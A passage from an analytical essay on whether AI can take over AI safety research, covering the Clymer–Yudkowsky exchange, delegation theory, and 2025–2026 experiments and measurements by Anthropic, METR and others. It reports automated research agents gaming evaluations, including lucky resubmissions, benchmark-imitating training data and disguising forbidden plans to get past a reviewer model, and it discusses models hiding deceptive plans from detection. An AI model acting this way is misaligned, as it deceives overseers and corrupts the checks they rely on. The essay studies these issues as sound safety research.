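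One reader doubted that an agent must have been faking if its good behaviour later fails. A kind and sensible musician put in charge of the economy might do terrible damage because she lacks a skill the job needs, even if she never pretended to be nice. Clymer replied that developers have to show separately that agents are as skilled as top human experts, which is his capability condition. Preventing this kind of failure therefore depends on whether people can test for the relevant skill.

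### Yudkowsky's question and Clymer's answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky asked Clymer how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could get an AI that they can justifiably trust to report good ones. He imagined a foundation that wrongly believes human-level AI is decades away. It holds essay contests to find out what it has got wrong, but its judges always give the prize to somebody who reassures them. He asked how the foundation could use those judgments to train an AI that tells it the truth. Yudkowsky wrote that ordinary machine learning can turn the ability to recognise a solution into the ability to produce one, but that these judges can't recognise one, and training will favour answers that exploit the flaws in their judgment.

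Clymer answered that people could extend their judgment in small steps. They might build an AI that faithfully simulates Yudkowsky doing three months of work. Many copies of it could then build and check one that does six months of work, and so on up to decades. Because each step is small, the main danger is that a simulation fakes good behaviour, which Clymer thinks researchers can learn to detect.

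Yudkowsky didn't think an AI could imitate him well without becoming dangerous. Another commenter objected that ten people working for three months can't always do what one person does in six, because some thinking has to be done in sequence. The commenter said that the research organisation Ought had tried splitting up work in roughly this way and it hadn't worked. Clymer then explained that he had chosen the simulations only because they were easy to discuss. He instead expects developers to train agents mostly on tasks with checkable answers and then fine-tune them on harder ones. The fine-tuning would train the agents to imitate how sensible people improve their opinions over time, rather than repeat the opinions people hold now.

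This is a partial answer. An AI that had learned to weigh evidence well might tell the foundation that it was wrong. But the foundation would have to choose the examples of good reasoning, and judges who reward reassuring conclusions may reward reassuring reasoning too. Clymer's method works where people are better at judging reasoning than conclusions. That is often true in mathematics and experimental science, but much less certain in the conceptual parts of alignment.

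A reader also asked what developers should do when they catch an AI planning to deceive them. Training the AI not to may only teach it to hide its plans, as Byrnes also warns. Clymer suggested keeping one detection method out of training and using it to check whether training against another method had removed the deception or only hidden it. The reader thought it would be very hard to tell whether the AI had stopped planning deception or developers had lost the ability to detect it, and Clymer agreed that the work would need care and a good deal of paranoia.

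Clymer thinks AI will do most of the research needed to make superintelligence safe. He roughly estimates that even six months of AI research at ten times human speed would equal about five years of human research. His estimate ignores the slow human steps that worry Byrnes. But he concludes that people should work now on handing the research over to AI safely.

### Delegating some decisions and keeping others

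In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when it is rational to let an AI decide for you. People often delegate to someone whose aims differ from theirs, such as a financial adviser who charges fees, because the adviser knows more. Herrmann and colleagues show mathematically that delegating every decision requires much more.

Suppose first that the AI wants exactly what you want but has different beliefs. You should be willing to let it make any decision whatever only if you "totally trust" it. That means that for every quantity $X$ and every number $t$,

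$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{you}}\big[X \mid \mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}(X) \ge t\big] \ge t$$

In words, if you learn only that the AI expects $X$ to be at least $t$, you should expect at least $t$ too. If the AI's values may also differ from yours, you need a stronger condition. Under some technical assumptions, once you learned exactly what the AI believes and wants, any preference you had between two acts would have to match the AI's. Herrmann and colleagues describe this as near-perfect alignment.

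You can rationally delegate a particular kind of decision to an AI with much less trust than you would need to accept all its opinions. Say you have to bet on which of two things is true, winning 1 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. You think each is equally likely, so you expect to gain nothing. You also believe that, whichever is true, the AI gives it a probability of 80% or 90%. The AI will then always bet correctly, so you should let it bet for you and win 1.

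A more capable AI may also face decisions you wouldn't have faced. For example, it might be able to manipulate people in ways you can't, so delegating to it can be unwise even if it would handle each of your own decisions better than you. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both you and the AI act to maximise expected value, which real people and language models often don't. They also take your beliefs about the AI as given, whereas in safety research the difficulty is forming justified beliefs about it.

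Still, this supports giving AI the experiments that people can check and keeping human judgment for conceptual questions and the overall safety assessment. Successors could divide the work this way even if they never trusted AI enough to hand all of it over. But checking takes time, and the speedup formula given earlier applies to it too. If people need one hour to check research that would have taken them ten hours to do, safety research can go at most ten times as fast as it does now. To go faster, they would have to check less of the research or find quicker ways of checking it.

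## Experiments in which AI systems did research

How much AI would speed up safety research depends on which parts of it AI can do. Since 2025, several groups have run experiments to find out. Some gave AI agents a research problem and graded what they produced. Others measured whether AI makes skilled people faster, or how long a task it can finish alone.

### Repairing known alignment failures

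The experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026 is the closest to what successors would want from AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train bad behaviour out of other language models. They picked ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals). In the main experiment, the agents worked on small open models with roughly two to seven billion weights.

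For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five other agents, the automated alignment researchers, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and the results so far, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before training anything, so that it couldn't invent a rationale afterwards. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. If the code passed, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one data-centre chip, and a separate program scored the result. The score and the code went onto a shared forum, where all five agents could build on them.

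Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes:

$$c = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on the third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If it gains nothing on one benchmark, its score is zero, so an agent can't score well by exploiting a single weak test. The agents never saw the test questions, and they didn't know that there was one more benchmark for each failure.

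A model that refused every request would resist jailbreaks perfectly but be useless, so Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, school mathematics or the ability to follow instructions. They counted damage as clear only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the interval for the original model's. This rule can miss moderate losses. On a test with 500 questions, for instance, a model that started at 70% could lose about eight percentage points and still pass. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods may have harmed abilities they didn't measure.

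The agents improved scores on all ten failures, and their top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmarks every time. The gains mostly held up when an AI auditor spent up to five turns trying to provoke the bad behaviour, and the methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents had only one benchmark to work with, the improvement didn't generalise. They needed several different tests of the same failure, which people had already built. This reliance on earlier human work is evidence against Redundancy, at least for this kind of work. A smaller experiment on sycophancy also provides evidence against it. Removing the literature survey cut the share of the gap closed from 29% to 21%, although Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once.

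### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then carried out and scored like any other method. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

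Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the humans had to submit a design without seeing any results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from each one. The best of 150 noisy scores is also partly luck. If 150 equally good methods had measurement errors with a standard deviation of three points, the top one would look about eight points better than it was. On three of the seven failures, the agents had little to beat, because no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the humans.

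The agents were clearly cheaper, at about $4 an hour each in model charges, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the human researchers. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus the chips, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200. A successor with a good scoring program could afford a very large number of attempts, even if each were less clever than a person's.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the agents needed direction by starting 30 runs from a human idea and letting the agents choose for themselves in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, and Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on this kind of task. But the agents in both groups had read the same survey of human research, so the comparison shows only that one more human idea added little. The agents mostly kept to well-known approaches.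 On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from the literature. When a judge rejected familiar ideas, the agents came up with more unusual ones, which worked much better in the power-seeking audit and worse in the sycophancy audit.

A monitor found 39 cases of cheating by agents among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a lucky score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. A few cases fit more than one category. Only one, a lucky resubmission, ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and Chen and colleagues excluded all 39 cases.

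A rate of 2.4% is low, but a search through 150 methods would still include three or four attempts to cheat. The figure also includes only the cheating that another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 recognised, and copies of one model may miss the same things. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder could tamper with the scoring itself.

### Weaker models working on stronger ones

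Successors will eventually have to align systems that are more capable than their helpers. Chen and colleagues made a first attempt at this by giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to align. On a common index of capability, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the early Opus 158. The early version had received some training on alignment data, but not most of the training Anthropic gives its products. Sonnet 5 could write training examples but couldn't change the training method.

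In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of examples. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the early Opus to 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 scores 72% after its full alignment training. The result is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit used to score it, and the audit covered ten failures that people already knew about. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the good behaviour would survive extensive RL on other tasks, the kind of training that Byrnes expects to undo it.

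Wen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work in parallel to find better ways to train a strong model when the only supervision came from a weaker one. This imitates, on a small scale, people supervising AI that is better than they are. The agents outperformed a limited human comparison, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. Chen and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that such agents are prone to cheating. A program could score the agents by how well the strong model performed afterwards. People supervising a superintelligence would often have no such score, so a method that scores well in this experiment might still fail for them.

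### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues studied what agents do when no program can check whether they are succeeding. They used the research questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data has been given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented chips and web access. The papers' authors then graded the result as if they were reviewing for a conference.

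The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tabular data 1 out of 6. But the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People stepped in only for things like a software bug, a deadline extension and a request to rewrite the drafts more clearly. Before the experiment, nine of eleven colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

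The agents made poor decisions about what to do next. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals inside the tabular model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

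The agents also made poor use of criticism. Each could send its draft to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper, and over about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The reviewer noticed many of the faults that the human graders later considered fatal, but it listed them among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train much better AI researchers. But because both papers were bad, they can't tell whether this reviewer can recognise a good paper or rejects everything.

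The graders saw at once that something was wrong with these papers, so the papers weren't quite the slop that Wentworth fears. But the graders had spent months on the same questions. One of the outside reviewing tools was much more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its reviews too much weight. If no human had spent months on the question, the people in charge might have had little more than such a tool to rely on.

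The results support Safety in one respect. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no attempt to hide or misrepresent data. The agents started with claims that would have made the papers more appealing, and dropped those claims when the experiments didn't support them.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, they had their own preferred approaches, and some were also co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain them. Stronger models have come out since. The standard was also high, because much useful safety research would never get into NeurIPS.

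AI-written papers have sometimes passed blind peer review. Sakana AI entered three for a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and because reviewing is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. The grades from Kirgis and colleagues come from people who knew the questions far better than an ordinary reviewer would, which partly makes up for the small number of papers in their study.

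### Open problems in mathematics

Open mathematical problems are a good test of the ceiling Byrnes expects, because there is no known answer for a model to copy, and a computer can check any proof the model finds.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website on Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. An AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AIs one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, solved two of the 68 (3%).

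That measured what AI could do with $300, and it soon looked like a poor guide to what AI could do with more. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved. The count includes solutions from Epoch AI's own attempts, some with larger budgets, and from anyone else, with or without AI. Many came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. None of the models Epoch AI had tested could have memorised the solutions, because none were trained on data from after June 2026.

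Some results in OpenAI's release have been verified more thoroughly than others. Anyone can run the checker on a Lean proof, so readers don't have to trust its author. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match what mathematicians meant. In Epoch AI's set, 50 of the statements come from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains, and Bloom reviewed those that Epoch AI had produced automatically. Some manuscripts in the release have no Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that their results could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Specialists have to check those manuscripts by reading them, which will take a long time in a release of about 700.

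In November, Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reported a much bigger result, that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. It also reported that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A newsletter is not a mathematical review, so this needs confirmation from people who have run the checker and read the statement it checks. How much Alpöge contributed would also matter a great deal, because the delegation argument needs AI that can do most of the research itself.

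Even without the Riemann Hypothesis, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is strictly limited to existing human knowledge. In July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) already described AI's contributions to research mathematics as significant and autonomous. Its example is the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

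Byrnes could still reply that he put particular weight on new conceptual frames, and that each of the 68 conjectures was stated in concepts mathematicians had already worked out. A proof may contain a new concept, but the benchmark doesn't reward one. He could also reply that mathematics is an ideal subject for the kind of RL he expected to take models past human data. On this reading, the models have passed the ceiling in the way he predicted, and it remains unclear whether they became less safe in the process.

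This evidence is of limited use for safety research, because Lean checks mathematical statements and nobody knows how to write "this agent is not scheming" as one. If researchers could reduce part of alignment to precise conjectures, they would have very strong help from AI systems with the proofs. At present humans do most of that reduction, so it is a good candidate for today's researchers to work on.

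### Whether AI makes skilled people faster

Successors could also keep people in charge and use AI as a tool. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports the best-known experiment on this, which is now dated. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had sixteen programmers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

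The AI tools in that trial are long out of date, so the 19% figure is not evidence about current models. But the gap between what the programmers believed and what happened is still a good reason to be careful with surveys in which people estimate their own speedup.

METR later tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many programmers withheld tasks they were no longer willing to do without AI. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial would understate the benefit. In its February 2026 update, METR reported signs of a speedup but considered the data too unreliable to say how large it was. Such trials may get harder to run as the tools improve.

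METR has since compared how much it costs people and AI to achieve the same improvement. Its "expenditure horizon" is the amount at which the two cost the same, and AI is cheaper only below it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that a person needs roughly 16 hours, at a cost of about $2,500, to make training another 1% faster.

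METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run trying to improve a competition program that people had already improved about 78 times. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300, though METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. The competition's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable in principle but that many weren't very original. Kirgis and colleagues list a large automated search by Prime Intellect, on the same competition, that reportedly beat its human baseline. Whether AI outperforms people therefore depends heavily on the budget and on which people it is compared with.

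*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, because the changes were of poor quality or broke the project's conventions. An agent that finishes a safety experiment may likewise leave much work for the person who has to rely on the results.

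### How long a task AI can finish

METR is better known for its time horizons, which people often cite as evidence that transformative AI is near. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in one hour.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in its collection, mostly software tasks. It then has the AI attempt all of them and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

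$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $k$ says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the probability is one half.

The horizon for 80% success is much shorter than the horizon for 50% success. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives $t = h \cdot 4^{-1/k}$. If $k$ is 0.86, a value chosen for illustration, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of only about 2.4 hours. If the curve holds that far out, its 95% horizon is about 24 minutes. Witkin complains in the essay *Against the METR graph* that the 50% figures get the attention, although METR also publishes the much shorter 80% horizons. The 80% horizons have grown at a similar rate, however, so the choice of threshold affects the length of the horizon much more than its growth rate.

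The relevant success threshold, 50% or 80%, depends on whether people can check the work. If a project has ten parts, all of which must be right, and an AI gets each part right 80% of the time, the whole project succeeds 11% of the time. At 50% per part, it almost never succeeds. But if people can recognise a failed part and have the AI try again, four independent attempts at 50% give a 94% chance of at least one success. A long 50% horizon is therefore very useful in programming and mathematics, but much less useful in conceptual alignment research, where people can't reliably tell which attempt succeeded.

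The human times are also less reliable than they look. According to emptysqua.re's *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR takes the geometric mean of successful attempts only, leaving out people who gave up, got the task wrong or ran out of time after eight hours. A hard task that defeats the slower half of the testers will therefore look shorter than it is.

METR's estimates seem fairly stable for models in the middle of its range. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave new estimates for 14 models on a revised set of tasks, and most fell within the margins of error of the old ones. The estimates for the best models are less reliable, because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and the best models fail too few. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less.

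METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, so the model could have been anywhere from no better than its best predecessor to about eleven times better. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR later called any value above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, but doubted that METR could build software tasks long enough to measure them.

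METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026, with many longer tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites figures from The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is well short of the 100 hours guessed, but the guess was about the old kind of task, so the two aren't strictly comparable. METR also had to estimate how long a person would need for many of the longest tasks, which adds another source of error.

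Given the trend, defenders of delegation can reasonably expect much longer horizons within a year or two, but that doesn't mean AI can take over a week of a researcher's actual job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents at the company completed only 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Research tasks inside a company depend on other people's work and unstated aims, while METR's tasks have mostly been self-contained and easy to score.

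### Tests of judgement, and a missing experiment

METR's November update also tried to measure judgement. In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

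These tests are unusually relevant to safety research because successors will need new evaluations for each new kind of agent and will have to weigh arguments that no experiment can settle. A group of METR employees may have its own tastes in evaluations, but a score of zero is hard to attribute to taste. That score and the rejected papers suggest that the models of 2026 are much better at carrying out research than at deciding what research is worth doing. Their judgement may also improve quickly, but few people tried to measure it until recently, and there is no long record from which to tell.

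An agent that helps repair known failures is already useful if someone supplies the list of failures. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Their agents would have nothing to optimise against in these cases. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. The five agents in their experiment could try 150 methods in two days because each trial was short. If every trial took five days, the same agents would need five months, which is most of the time available in some of the scenarios considered earlier. For this reason, Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

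None of these experiments had AI attempt the task at issue in the delegation argument, which is to make an agent clearly more capable than the researcher safe, and to know afterwards that it is safe. Sonnet 5's work on the early Opus came closest, with a gap of two points and a list of failures drawn up in advance. Researchers could go further without building anything dangerous by extending OpenAI's plan to misalign models on purpose. A team of people and weaker models would try to repair a strong model that had a planted flaw, then say how confident it was that the model was safe. If the team was often confident and wrong, that would be strong evidence against Checking. Good results would be weaker evidence for it, because a flaw that people know how to plant may be easier to find than one that arises on its own in training.

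## Measured use of AI in laboratories and the wider economy

The companies that build language models use them before anyone else, often by months. If the models were already transforming research, the effect should be visible at these companies first. The companies have published many figures about themselves since mid-2026, and in November an outside group checked the most important one.

### Who writes the code

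Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before the company released Claude Code, its programming agent, in February 2025. To calculate the share, Anthropic counts the merged lines it can trace to Claude. The result may be too low, because the tracing has gaps and the other lines include files that ordinary software generates automatically. Anthropic's leaders say 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. The codebase is private, so outsiders can't repeat the count.

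In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. After six months, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that this hadn't happened even at Anthropic. By January 2026 a company spokesperson put the share there at 70% to 90% (Fortune, 2026), so the prediction came roughly true at Anthropic, but late. Figures elsewhere were much lower. Microsoft reported about 30% in April 2025, and a study in *Science* found that AI had written about 29% of recent Python functions from the United States on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

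AI can write a large share of the code while doing a much smaller share of the work. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reader explains why in a discussion of the figure started by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needs as much of that work, their output can at most double, however fast the coding gets. An eightfold rise therefore means each line now gets far less human work. Claude has taken over some of that work, but some of the extra code is probably code nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

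In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Claude did not save Anthropic four years of work, because nobody was going to spend that long on them.

Anthropic says that human review of the extra code has become a bottleneck, citing Amdahl's law. It now has Claude read every proposed change as well. In a test on past code, this automatic review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's website, but people would still have had to find the rest.

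### Who directs the research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is a more direct attempt to measure research. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the result depends partly on how generously Claude rates its own work. If the rating standard stayed the same, the rise is better evidence than the level.

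If the 26% is a share of researchers' time, and Claude did all of that work instantly but gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A much larger speedup would have to come from the other 74%, where people still lead and Claude assists.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can judge what to do next. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. A researcher who always took Claude's advice would therefore give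 up many good decisions along with the bad ones, so to benefit she would have to know when she was about to go wrong.

OpenAI made a similar claim in September 2026. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had still needed human intervention. An agent that often needs human help with a day's work is well short of a researcher who could take over a field. OpenAI aims to build such a researcher by March 2028 and hopes it will advance both deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its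 own development?*.

### Whether the models now improve faster

Code and tasks are inputs to research, but Usefulness depends on whether research progresses faster, and there is now an estimate of this for capabilities research. Anthropic has a reason to track this estimate because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on which safeguards go with which capabilities, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches the threshold if capabilities advance, or it expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if automation is a plausible cause.

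The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic published in September 2026, found no sustained doubling due to AI. It did find some acceleration, of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.)

METR staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October, reviewing data on training, computing, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that the company's models have risen on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reports. The system card for a different model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration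 at about 1.7 times. Mowshowitz explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes new, unreleased models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR thinks they can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. But the staff mostly use AI as an assistant, and METR heard of few fully autonomous contributions.

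This is the best available evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research, but it is shaky. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with models from other companies included. The index also favours tasks with clear answers. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better than it is.

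Readers can't check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and defended the redactions, saying the details could show other companies how to go faster. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), along with a promise that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis.

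METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* explains. It has also criticised Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, which Anthropic had denied.

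The staff give much higher estimates than the index. In March, the median estimate among 130 researchers was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. In informal polls in October, people using the best internal model estimated about 12 times as much. Infobae reports that METR considers the October polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster.

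Language models have perhaps doubled the pace of work at Anthropic, but they aren't yet transformative there, and researchers still direct the work. Even a doubling is hard to fit with Byrnes's comparison of the models to PyTorch and Google. AI researchers were already using both tools during the period METR took as its baseline, so the acceleration is in addition to whatever those tools contributed.

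### Why researchers may have sped up more than research

If the pace of AI progress doubles, the people doing the research could have sped up by much more. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing. Cotra calculates that if the two used to contribute equally, and computing keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to grow three times as fast for the pace of progress to double. If efficiency used to contribute two thirds, it has to grow two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

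Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose labour $L$ and computing for experiments $E$ matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to

$$L^{1/2}E^{1/2}$$

With the same amount of computing, discoveries then come three times as fast only if there is nine times as much labour, so Cotra's range of two to three becomes four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so she guesses that the speedup of researchers has to be about tenfold by now. She stresses that this guess is very uncertain, but notes that it is close to the staff's own answer of 12.

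The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because METR doesn't trust the polls and the tenfold figure depends heavily on the exponents. Tripling the rate of discovery would take about 5 times as much labour if labour's exponent were two thirds, and 27 times as much if it were one third.

If Cotra is roughly right, though, safety research could speed up more than capabilities research, because some of it, like the half-hour training runs of Chen and colleagues, needs few chips. The limit on experiments would hardly matter for theory, which needs almost no chips. But the tenfold speedup seems to come largely from AI writing code and running experiments, and theorists do little of either. METR measured only capabilities, so we can't infer from its result how much faster Anthropic's safety research goes. Anthropic could help by publishing a comparable figure for its alignment teams.

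### When the loop would sustain itself

If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, progress might keep accelerating by itself, or it might taper off because the remaining ideas are harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains what determines which happens.

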